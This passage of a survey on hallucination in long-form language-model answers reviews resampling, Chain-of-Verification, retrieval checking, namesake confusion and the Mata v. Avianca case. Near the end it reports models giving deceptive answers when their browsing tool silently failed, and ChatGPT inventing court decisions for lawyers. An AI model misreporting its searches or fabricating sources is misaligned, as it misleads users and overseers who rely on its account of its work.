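The figures also cover only false claims. If true claims in the same parts of the answer had lower entropy too, a detector might still rank the false ones as more suspect. Chakrabarti reports no direct comparison of detectors on these claims and describes the argument as one about mechanism.

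### True details that other samples leave out

Resampling can also flag a true detail, such as Tveitmoen's work on corals, because other samples leave it out. Suppose a model has learned a fact well but includes it in only 30% of the biographies it writes. The fact will score about 0.3 on average, and there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of five new biographies will mention it. An invented detail that recurs in 20% of them will score nearly as high. Taking more samples won't solve this, because the score reflects how often the model brings up the subject as well as how reliably it recalls the fact.

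Asking about the detail directly helps distinguish a learned fact from an invented one. If the program asks "What did Ingrid Tveitmoen study?" several times, each answer has to address her subject. A model that has learned she studied corals should usually say so, while one that made this up is more likely to give varying answers. *IUQ* asks about each claim this way, independently of the long answers.

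In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, asking direct questions worked less well overall than comparing claims with whole answers, partly because many small claims don't make good questions. It may therefore be better to ask direct questions only about claims that most samples neither support nor contradict, which would also reduce the number of model calls. A direct question still wouldn't catch the error about the merged skier, since the model would probably say she won the same Olympic medal every time.

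## Having the model question and revise its own draft

Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) also uses direct questions about single claims, and is meant to correct an answer as well as find its errors. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those questions and revise the draft. The same model did every step, without a search engine.

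### Four steps and four variants

In their main example, a user asks for some politicians who were born in New York City.

1. **Draft.** The model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
2. **Questions.** Given the request and the draft, it writes questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answers.** It answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens, New York City, and Bloomberg in Boston.
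4. **Revision.** It writes a new list, which keeps Trump and leaves out Clinton and Bloomberg.

The model could give both birthplaces correctly, yet it had listed two people who are famous as New York politicians but come from elsewhere.

The four variants differ mainly in what the model can see during the third step:

- **Joint:** one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view.
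- **Two-step:** a second prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- **Factored:** each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.
- **Factor+revise:** the model answers as in the factored version. A further prompt for each question then compares the answer with the draft and states whether they conflict.

Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to stay consistent with what is already in its input. If x is the request, y the draft and q a question, the joint version draws its answer from p(a | x, y, q) and the factored version from p(a | q). Suppose the draft wrongly says that a composer studied in Vienna. If the model can see the draft, "Vienna" becomes a likely answer to "Where did she study?" even if the model would otherwise have said Graz. The check then repeats the error it should have caught, much as in snowballing. Asking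 each question in a separate prompt also stops one wrong answer from influencing the next. But a question can still repeat the draft's error, as "Who taught her in Vienna?" would.

The model can also go wrong when it compares its answers with the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate this comparison with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The model asks itself when Texas seceded from Mexico, answers 1836, and is supposed to notice an inconsistency. But the dates are for different events, and both are correct. A question that doesn't match the claim can therefore lead the model to remove a true statement.

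### The 2023 results

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested CoVe on Llama 65B, a base model that needed worked examples in its prompts. One test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The two-step version did best on this test, raising precision from 0.17 to 0.36. Wrong names fell by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38. The revised answers averaged about one name each, and nearly two-thirds of those names were still wrong.

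Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. This gap is the main argument for the method. Hiding the draft from the model explains only part of it, because recalling where a named person was born is also easier than recalling people born in a given city.

The 70% figure helps explain the lost names. If the model is right 70% of the time about people who belong on the list, and the revision keeps only those who pass, the average number of correct names should fall from 0.59 to about 0.41, close to the actual 0.38. A wrong name should survive only if the model gives the same wrong city again. If the model is equally accurate about these people, at most 30% of the wrong names should survive, and about 23% did. The model probably often repeated its error without seeing the draft, though the final step may also have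 failed to drop some names.

For biographies, multiplying the FActScore by the average number of claims gives a rough count of true and false claims:

| Version | FActScore | Claims per answer | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about 3.8 false claims per biography (52%) and about 0.5 true ones (5%). Removing the same number of claims at random would have eliminated only 1.9 false ones. The other versions were less selective. The factored version cut false claims by 42% and true ones by 20%, while the joint version cut false claims by 31% and true ones by 16%.

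These are net figures, so a revision that removed two true claims and added two others would show no loss. The shorter text may also have raised the score, since later claims in a biography tend to be less accurate. Dhuliawala and colleagues checked the effect of length on another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, and found that cutting its biographies to ten sentences raised the score only from 41.3 to 42.7.

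The factor+revise version of CoVe took Llama 65B past ChatGPT, which scored 58.7. But ChatGPT's biographies contained 34.7 claims on average, of which about 20 were true, more than twice as many true claims as in Llama's revised texts. PerplexityAI, which uses search, scored lower than CoVe overall, at 61.6, but did better on the rarest facts.

CoVe can revise a draft without losing content. On 418 questions with several short answers each, the factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so the revisions must have added some correct answers.

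The form of the verification questions also mattered. On 55 harder list questions, such as naming Mexican animated horror films, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open verification questions and 0.19 with yes/no ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to confirm a claim phrased as a yes/no question, whether or not it was true. In the joint version both kinds scored 0.15, so open questions seem to help only when the draft isn't in the prompt.

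### Later tests on stronger models

The largest later test in this group covers short answers, mathematics and code. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared CoVe with other correction methods on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, using about 100 questions from each of seven sets. These are the average accuracies for three of them:

| Questions | No correction | CoVe | Step-by-step prompt |
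|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts that must be combined) | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 37.4% | 16.5% |

CoVe gained 2.3 points on HotpotQA, the closest of the seven benchmarks to factual prose. Telling the model to reason step by step gained slightly more. CoVe's large gain on GPQA is harder to interpret because the starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% that guessing would score on GPQA's usual four options. A score that low suggests that some uncorrected answers failed for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as their format.

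Tie and colleagues also measured how often CoVe helped and harmed when Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied it. On HotpotQA it corrected 52.1% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of the right ones. Those rates sound favourable, but a strong model has far more right answers to spoil. If a model starts with accuracy A, the change in accuracy is

0.521 · (1 − A) − 0.067 · A,

which is zero at A = 88.6%. Claude's accuracy without correction was 88.3%, so at these rates its gain would be about 0.2 points. A more accurate model would lose by using CoVe unless it also spoiled fewer right answers. The calculation is only a guide, because the answers that Claude corrected seem to have come from several models.

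Tie and colleagues conclude that extra correction adds little for reasoning models and takes more time. DeepSeek-V3, which they put in this group because its training drew on a reasoning model, stayed close to its uncorrected accuracy on most test sets. QwQ-32B improved considerably on most of them, but it started from unusually low scores, such as 20% on a coding test. These results are averages across several correction methods that use no outside information, so they don't show the effect of CoVe alone.

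The test probably also understates what CoVe can do. The figures for one of the maths sets list a single model call per question for CoVe, which suggests the test used the joint version, the weakest of the three tested on biographies. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) adapted CoVe to mathematics using the factored version, to make it a stronger baseline. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, ran CoVe on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but they measured the variety of the models' ideas rather than their accuracy.

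None of these experiments repeats the 2023 test on biographies. A current model may still make many errors about obscure people, which would give CoVe more to correct than on HotpotQA. But CoVe could correct those errors only if the model gives the right answers when asked separately.

### Whether models can correct themselves

Some researchers doubt that a model can find its own mistakes without outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that such attempts can make the reasoning worse, and that correction works best with reliable outside feedback.

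Some of Tie and colleagues' results support the sceptics. Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its earlier attempts, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 11 points without tools and raised it by 7 points with them. But Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer with no outside help, raised accuracy by nearly 5 points. In mathematics, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (*Sample, Align, Synthesize*, 2025) had two models judge which of their own five solutions were correct. This was 2 to 3 points less accurate than taking the most common answer.

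*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models could find and fix their faulty reasoning when given the correct answer, which makes the task easier. It argues that a model that fails with the answer is unlikely to succeed without it. Accuracy tended to be lower where the models' corrections were longer, including in reasoning models. By contrast, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models could recover from errors planted in their mathematical reasoning, even without training as reasoning models.

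One defense of CoVe is that in its factored version, the model answers plain questions without seeing the draft, whereas a model reviewing its draft has to read it and disagree with it. The snowballing experiments suggest that this difference matters, since GPT-4 rejected most of its own false justifications when asked about them separately.

The biography results only partly support it. Hiding the draft, which is the difference between the joint and factored versions, added 2.9 points. The explicit comparison in factor+revise added another 7.7 points, even though the model sees the draft again in that step. By then it also has an answer it gave without seeing the draft, so it only has to notice that two short texts disagree. The model seems to make poor use of the evidence in the separate answers unless a prompt makes it compare them with the draft.

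Answering a question in isolation can't give the model a fact it never learned. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested, for example, almost never corrected their first wrong fact when asked about it separately. In such cases CoVe may confirm the false claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes this risk for specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest adding search to the third step.

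The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from reasoning tasks, where checking a step can be as hard as producing it. The method suits biographies better because they break down into independent questions, but whether it works there depends mainly on how much the model knows about the person.

### Training self-verification into the model

CoVe takes a lot of compute. With 16 questions, the factored version needs 16 prompts to answer them, and factor+revise needs another 16 to compare the answers with the draft. Several groups have therefore trained models to check their own output as they generate it.

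Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, built training examples that resemble CoVe. A model answers a question, then answers a related question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again while seeing the related question and its answer. If the first and last answers agree, the example ends with that answer. Otherwise, it ends with a refusal. The wrong answers stay in the text, but the researchers excluded them from the training objective so that the model wouldn't learn to produce them.

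The researchers compared this method, VeriFY, with having the model refuse to answer whenever several of its sampled answers disagree. The table shows the percentages of trivia questions that models answered correctly and incorrectly. The models declined to answer the rest.

| Model | Untrained: right / wrong | Sampling: right / wrong | VeriFY: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
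| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |

With Gemma, VeriFY left slightly fewer wrong answers than sampling and lost slightly fewer right ones. With the other two models, sampling left fewer wrong answers but lost many more right ones. Altinisik and colleagues found that smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge whether their samples agreed, so a better judge might have improved the sampling method.

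The training examples come from separate prompts, but the trained model writes the whole sequence in one pass, so its first answer is in its context when it answers the related question, as in joint CoVe. The tests cover only short questions with one answer.

Two other methods apply to long answers. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about a request, list the claims it might make, and give each a confidence score. A program then drops the low-scoring claims, and the model writes the answer from the rest. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%.

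During training, each true claim added 0.4 to the reward and each false claim subtracted 0.6. A claim therefore raised the expected reward only if its chance of being true was above 60%. This is similar to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams. Liu and Wang trained the confidence scores separately from accuracy. When they rewarded both at once, about 95% of the scores were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true.

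The trained confidence scores were no better at ranking claims in biographies than the untrained model's token probabilities (an AUROC of 0.676 against 0.691). The improvement on biographies seems to come more from changes in which claims the model makes and keeps than from a better ability to tell which are true. Liu and Wang measured recall on a different set of prompts, so we don't know how much true content the biographies lost. They also trained Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model. Its accuracy on general factual prompts rose from 53.2% to 80.4%, but its accuracy on biographies was only 24.6% after training.

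*Only Say What You Know* trains reasoning models to label each step of their thinking as reliable or unreliable and to answer from the reliable steps. The labels in the training data came from checking each step against search results. For biographies, this raised the F1@K score from 39.9 to 49.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 43.5 to 54.7 for Qwen3 14B, so ordinary thinking had left errors that the models could learn to avoid. Training Qwen3 8B to abstain when it was likely to be wrong lowered its score to 21.9.

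Training a model to judge answers may also improve the answers it writes. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge whether its own solutions were correct made it better at solving problems. That result comes from reasoning tasks, where a program can check whether a solution is correct.

### Merging several samples into one answer

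Another way to improve a draft is to merge it with other samples into a new answer. Unlike filtering by agreement, which deletes claims from one answer, merging can add facts that the draft left out.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, merge samples token by token. They put each sampled answer rⱼ into its own prompt, followed by the original request x again. The model then continues all the prompts in parallel, and at each position the program picks the token with the highest total:

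yₜ = arg max Σⱼ log p(yₜ | x, rⱼ, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Adding logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two of three samples give the year of a prize as 1978 and the other gives 1974. The first two prompts might each assign a probability of 0.8 to 1978 and 0.1 to 1974, while the third assigns 0.1 to 1978 and 0.8 to 1974. The products are 0.064 for 1978 and 0.008 for 1974, so the program writes 1978.

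When Llama 3 8B listed five achievements for each of a set of computer scientists, this raised the number of correct statements from 1.28 to 2.00 per person. Cheng and colleagues also tested methods that have the model write a new answer from the facts the samples share. These are the results for long answers to LongFact prompts, where recall is measured against a target of 128 true claims:

| Method, Llama 3 8B | Precision | Recall |
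|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| Rewriting from passages the samples share | 92.5% | 47.3% |
| Rewriting from facts the samples support | 91.8% | 47.7% |
| Token-by-token merging | 92.2% | 77.7% |

All three methods improved precision by about two points, but the two rewriting methods lost about a third of the true content, while token-by-token merging gained some. With four samples, merging took 11 times as long per token as an ordinary answer, compared with 19 and 71 times for the rewriting methods.

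Ghosh and colleagues instead line up five sampled answers word by word, using an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. A second model judges whether the differing passages mean the same thing. The program keeps the text that appears in enough of the answers, and the second model repairs the grammar. In a test on biographies of 25 people, this method produced an average of 19.0 true and 8.6 false claims per biography, while building the answer from a claim graph produced 27.3 true and 20.8 false. The second model also used 82% fewer tokens than with the claim graph, because the method doesn't split every sample into claims.

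In the larger comparison, a refusal to write a biography counts as a perfect precision score. The model mostly refused to write about the people it had the least information about, so this scoring overstates the accuracy of the biographies it did write.

Merging worked well against invented references. When asked for sources to support false scientific statements, Qwen2.5 72B had an average hallucination score of 0.66. Merging five of its answers, by keeping only text found in at least half of them, cut the score to 0.08, mostly because the program had too little text left and declined to answer. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model writing a single answer, scored 0.74.

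*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses agreement between samples to train the model instead. The method rewards answers whose claims appear in many other samples and penalises those whose claims don't, so that a user later needs only one answer. Because training doesn't check claims against a source, it rewards a false claim that the model makes in nearly every sample as much as a true one.

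## Checking claims against retrieved sources

A model that mixes up facts about two people with the same name may give the same false answer in every sample and again when it checks its own draft. A retrieval check can catch this error because its evidence comes from outside the model. It can also supply the right date or name, which disagreement between samples doesn't. But it works only if a reliable source covers the claim and the program finds that source and reads it correctly.

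### From a doubtful claim to a corrected sentence

FActScore, SAFE and BAFE use retrieved text to score an answer. Programs that correct answers follow similar steps, then edit the text. Suppose a biography of Ingrid Tveitmoen, the invented marine biologist, mentions the Halvorsen Medal and adds, "She won it in 1974."

1. A language model makes the claim self-contained: "The marine biologist Ingrid Tveitmoen won the Halvorsen Medal in 1974."
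2. It writes a search query, such as "Ingrid Tveitmoen marine biologist Halvorsen Medal year".
3. The program fetches passages, one of which lists her as the 1978 winner.
4. A model judges that the passage contradicts the claim.
5. The model changes 1974 to 1978, or deletes the sentence if no passage gives a year.

For the first step, *LongDPO* (2025) prompts the model to add missing subjects and replace pronouns. Without enough context, a verdict can be meaningless. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and labelled them supported, though a title alone isn't a claim about her. The query in the second step leaves out 1974 because including it would favour pages that contain that year.

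The fourth step works best with three possible verdicts, such as "support", "refute" and "not enough info", which are the options in the judging prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A program can keep a supported claim and correct a refuted one. When there isn't enough information, it can search again, mark the claim as unconfirmed or delete it.

RARR, a 2023 method for revising drafts, keeps edits small. In the version that *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) adapts for financial questions, the model finds where a claim conflicts with the evidence and changes as little text as possible, up to a fixed limit. This protects the rest of the draft but can leave text that depended on the error. For example, if a biography gives the wrong date for Tveitmoen's medal and then has him retiring "ten years later, in 1984", correcting only the medal date makes the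 two sentences inconsistent.

### Checking after the draft or while writing

Checking sentences as the model writes them avoids that problem. *Ever* (2023) describes a method that validates each new sentence and corrects it before the model continues, to prevent snowballing. If the model writes that a composer studied in Vienna, the program can correct this to Graz before the model names her teachers.

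The benefit of correcting claims during generation depends on how many errors result from earlier ones. Judging by the links between neighbouring claims, correcting each false claim before the next one would prevent at most about 10% of errors in GPT-4o's biographies and 21% in Qwen3 8B's answers to LongFact prompts. These estimates exclude errors that affect a whole biography, such as a mistaken identity. Early checks matter more in text such as Singh and Pawar's financial reports, where one wrong figure can alter several calculations.

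Checking during writing is slower than checking a finished draft, because the program has to check each sentence before writing the next. If a check takes five seconds, ten sentences take 50 seconds. A program that has the full draft can check all ten at once in about five seconds. It can also take into account how later sentences use a claim before editing that claim.

Giving the model sources as it writes doesn't guarantee it uses them well. When Tu and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages, the number of unsupported claims still rose towards the end of the answers. In *Micro-Macro Retrieval* (2026), Feng, Li and colleagues argue that redundant passages and long reasoning make factual errors worse, and that key information should stay close to the sentence that uses it. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to retrieve information as it writes, and report fewer hallucinations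 in long answers.

### Error rates with browsing on and off

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it charted the percentage of false claims in seven models' answers to LongFact and FActScore prompts with browsing disabled. A second chart showed the rates for five of those models with browsing enabled. LongFact is split into concepts and objects, and the FActScore prompts ask for biographies.

| Model | Concepts: off | On | Objects: off | On | Biographies: off | On |
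|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 6.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | – | 1.1 | – | 5.6 | – |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it reduced the error rate by 73% to 86%. It had much less effect on concepts, which the models mostly described correctly from memory, and o4-mini's error rate on them went up. Browsing also made up for much of the difference in what the models knew about people. On biographies, o4-mini's error rate was 34 percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking's without browsing, but about 4 points higher with it.

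If errors are independent, a biography with 40 claims has only a 67% chance of being error-free even when the error rate is 1% per claim, and a 22% chance when it is 3.7%.

These figures measure the effect of search during writing, not of correcting a finished draft. They may also overstate the benefit, because OpenAI's grader used the web too. If the model and the grader both relied on a page with the same error, the grader would count the error as correct. It might also mark a true claim as false if the claim came from the model's training and the grader couldn't find it online. The charts also don't show how many claims the answers contained, so some of the improvement could come from the models making fewer or safer claims.

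The effect was even larger on short questions about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports a 33% hallucination rate for o3 on PersonQA. OpenAI's later card for ChatGPT agent explained that the earlier tests had run without browsing, and reported a rate of 2.4% for o3 with browsing. ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, had a rate of 4.3%. These questions suit a search engine because they are based on facts that were already public.

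Gains on everyday questions seem to be smaller. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays Mashable's account of OpenAI's documentation, reports that browsing cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate from 10.9% to 5.8%, a 47% reduction. In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI reported that with search enabled for both models, responses with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5.1 Thinking. It noted that the models it used as graders can make mistakes, and that a far smaller share of claims than of responses contain errors.

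The hallucination tests in two newer system cards compare each model with its predecessor, rather than the same model with browsing on and off. Both use conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it tended to make more claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated fewer of the errors that users had flagged.

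### Adding search to Chain-of-Verification

Search and CoVe's self-questioning may help with different facts. In 2023 tests, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that the search-based PerplexityAI had higher precision than CoVe on very rare facts but lower precision on more frequent ones. One explanation is that Llama 65B, the model that ran CoVe, had learned the common facts well enough to correct its drafts but had never learned many of the rare ones.

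The comparison is rough because the two systems used different models and wrote answers of different lengths. Multiplying precision by length gives PerplexityAI about 25 true and 16 false claims per biography, compared with 9 true and 3.5 false for CoVe. The scoring also relied on Wikipedia, so it could have penalised true claims that PerplexityAI found elsewhere.

When search is added to CoVe, the model still writes the verification questions but answers them from retrieved documents. The version in *When Self-Verification Hurts* keeps the main advantage of factored CoVe by answering each question in a separate call that includes the evidence but not the draft. A final call then revises the draft using those answers.

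*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes CoVe-RAG+, a more elaborate system for engineering documents. It retrieves documents before drafting, then writes a question about each claim in the draft and answers it from the documents. If it has low confidence in an answer, it retrieves more documents and tries again. If it still can't verify a claim, it flags the claim for the user.

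The paper's FActScores shouldn't count as evidence that adding search improves CoVe. It reports 55.9 for CoVe, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already reported the same three scores for Llama 65B's biographies with no verification, with joint CoVe and with factor+revise, respectively. The 28% improvement is also the same in both papers. Such an exact match is hard to explain as coincidence, because the task and systems were different.

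### Namesakes and merged lives

Search can make a biography worse if it finds the wrong person. Wikipedia has more than 20 entries for people and things called "Michael Jackson", according to *Namesakes* (2021), and its disambiguation pages for some names list hundreds. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from such pages and found that they referred to an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries each. With 4.6 candidates, a random choice would be right about 22% of the time. A search engine that favours well-known people could do worse than that when the biography is about the least known person with the name.

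If a program checking Tveitmoen's biography retrieves the page of the famous skier with the same name, it may replace the biologist's correct birthplace with the skier's, introducing an error that wasn't in the draft.

If the draft has already merged the two women, checking each claim separately may not reveal it:

| Claim about "Ingrid Tveitmoen" | Source that supports it | True of the biologist? |
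|---|---|---|
| She studied cold-water corals | University page | Yes |
| She won the Halvorsen Medal | List of winners | Yes |
| She won an Olympic medal | Skier's page | No |
| She trained in Lillehammer | Skier's page | No |

Suppose a generated biography of a biologist takes half its claims from sources about another person with the same name. A checker that matches sources only by name will find support for every claim, so it will report a factual precision (the share of claims that sources support) of 100%. If it counts only the claims that are true of the biologist, precision is 50%. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* shows that models can produce such biographies when prompted, combining true claims about different people into a false account of one person.

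Making claims self-contained doesn't prevent confusion between two people with the same name if the added description already combines them, as in "the biologist and Olympic skier Ingrid Tveitmoen". A safer method is to establish which person the user means, using details such as a birth year or employer, and then accept only sources about that person. The program can also group the supporting pages by person and flag a biography that draws on pages about more than one person.

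### Missing evidence

There may be no reliable page about an obscure person, and even when evidence exists, a program may not have it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) had a model judge the same claims using two collections of documents, one selected and one full. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that fact-checkers had examined. With the selected collection, nearly all the annotated evidence reached the model. The full collection contained every page the annotators cited for only 39 of 99 claims.

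| Claims from AVeriTeC | Judged correctly, selected collection | Judged correctly, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| False (66) | 42 (64%) | 20 (30%) |
| True (21) | 17 (81%) | 14 (67%) |

The model thus failed to refute 46 of the 66 false claims with the full collection. A program that deletes only refuted claims would leave those 46 in the text. Better evidence would help, but even with the selected collection, the model misjudged more than a third of the false claims.

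Deleting every unsupported claim can remove claims that a wider search would support. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against both the web and the subject's Wikipedia article. A check against Wikipedia alone would have rejected about three in five of the claims that the web supported. Some of these may have been in the article but missed, because the program used keyword search on 25-word passages. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so searching the web instead would have lost few supported claims.

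A person can review the rejected claims. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) used GPT-4o with search to label each claim in a set of test answers true, false or unverifiable. People then checked all 599 claims, from two models, that it had labelled false or unverifiable. Reviewing only the rejections is a sensible use of limited time, since VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances in the earlier audit. But it will miss a false claim that a mistaken source appears to confirm.

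### Recent events and mistaken sources

A fixed collection can't support claims about events after its date. The Wikipedia copy that Amatya and colleagues used was from 2023, so a true claim about an award in 2025 would have failed. Live search can avoid this. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including current events and news. But the grader also had web access, so if the first reports of an event were wrong, it could have accepted the same mistake.

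Search can also fail without the user knowing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking questions that required browsing, but made every call to the browsing tool return an error. The model gave deceptive responses 9.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.1 Thinking's 9.4%. In a similar test for the GPT-6 Astra card, models had to acknowledge in their final message that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A program can guard against this by recording which pages the tool returned instead of relying on the model's account of its search.

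Several sources may repeat one original mistake. If an obituary gives the wrong year for Tveitmoen's medal and three websites copy it, a search will find four pages that agree. Counting pages would then make the wrong year seem better supported than it is. Tracing the pages back to the obituary would show that they are only one source.

Comparing sources can expose some mistakes. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) has a model compare a claim from one article with other documents and rate how likely it is that they conflict. The prompt includes a warning that a document can mention the same people or things and still be irrelevant, as in the namesake problem. A conflict doesn't show which source is right, and the method misses errors that every source repeats. CoVe-RAG+ ranks documents by the authority and date of their source,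 which may help settle a conflict, though a recent page can copy an old mistake.

### Searching only for disputed claims

Checking every claim takes more compute than resampling. The table compares designs for a biography with 23 claims, assuming one model call to write each query, including any rewriting of the claim, and one call to judge the evidence for each claim. It leaves out the final edit.

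| Design | Extra model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Resample five answers | 6 | 0 |
| One search per claim | 47 | 23 |
| Five searches per claim | 139 | 115 |
| Resample, then search once for the 12 most disputed claims | 30 | 12 |

Five of the resampling calls take more compute than the others because each generates a whole biography. Resampling's main advantage is that it scores every claim, even when no source exists. A search covers only what someone has published, but it can confirm a true detail that the other samples left out.

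The results that Bouchard and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies give a rough idea of what a combined design could achieve. If a program searched for only the less consistent half of the claims and the search always gave the right verdict, the average result per biography would be:

| Treatment of the less consistent half | True claims left | False claims left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
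| Keep everything | 15.8 | 6.0 | 72% |
| Delete it | 9.8 | 1.1 | 90% |
| Search and delete only false claims | 15.8 | 1.1 | 93% |

Most of the benefit is in the true claims the program keeps. A real search would make mistakes, so 93% is an upper limit for this design when it only deletes claims. Replacing false claims with correct ones could raise precision slightly further.

A more selective design, in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), uses two signals instead of comparing whole answers. The first is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict on a claim. The second is whether its reasoning stays consistent when the prompt challenges it. Together they determine how much to search:

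| | Consistent reasoning | Inconsistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | No search | Targeted search on the points that conflict |
| **Low certainty** | Targeted search for information the model identifies as missing | Deep search |

If a model is certain and consistent about a false claim, neither design will search for it. This lets through common misconceptions and merged identities, which are among the errors that search is best at catching. The false claims left in the Gemini biographies, an average of 1.1 per biography, are in the half of the claims that the program never looks up. As with resampling alone, the proportion of errors missed could grow as models improve.

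A program that searches for sources only when a claim's entropy is above a threshold may also miss false claims that follow another false claim, because these tended to have lower entropy in Chakrabarti's data. If the program finds a false claim, it should therefore also check the claims that depend on it, even if the samples agree about them.

A program could reduce these gaps by always using one search to establish who the person is, and by looking up a random sample of the claims it would otherwise skip. In the Gemini biographies, about one in ten of the claims that were more consistent across samples was false. Looking up 50 such claims across many biographies would find about five errors on average, enough to show that agreement between samples was not a safe reason to skip the search.

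## False claims about real people and events in use

Laboratory tests usually count every false claim equally, whether it concerns a date or a crime. Court papers and regulatory complaints show what happens when false claims reach people outside the laboratory, as well as what the user asked and whether anyone checked the claims. Only the first of the four cases below has produced findings of fact, and the accounts of the other three rely heavily on one side's allegations.

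### Invented court decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up. Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) lists six decisions that the lawyers eventually admitted did not exist.

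The invented court decisions contained many true details. One, called "Varghese", named three real judges, although one of them belonged to a different court. Its docket number and citation belonged to other cases. Another decision mentioned a real plane crash from 1991.

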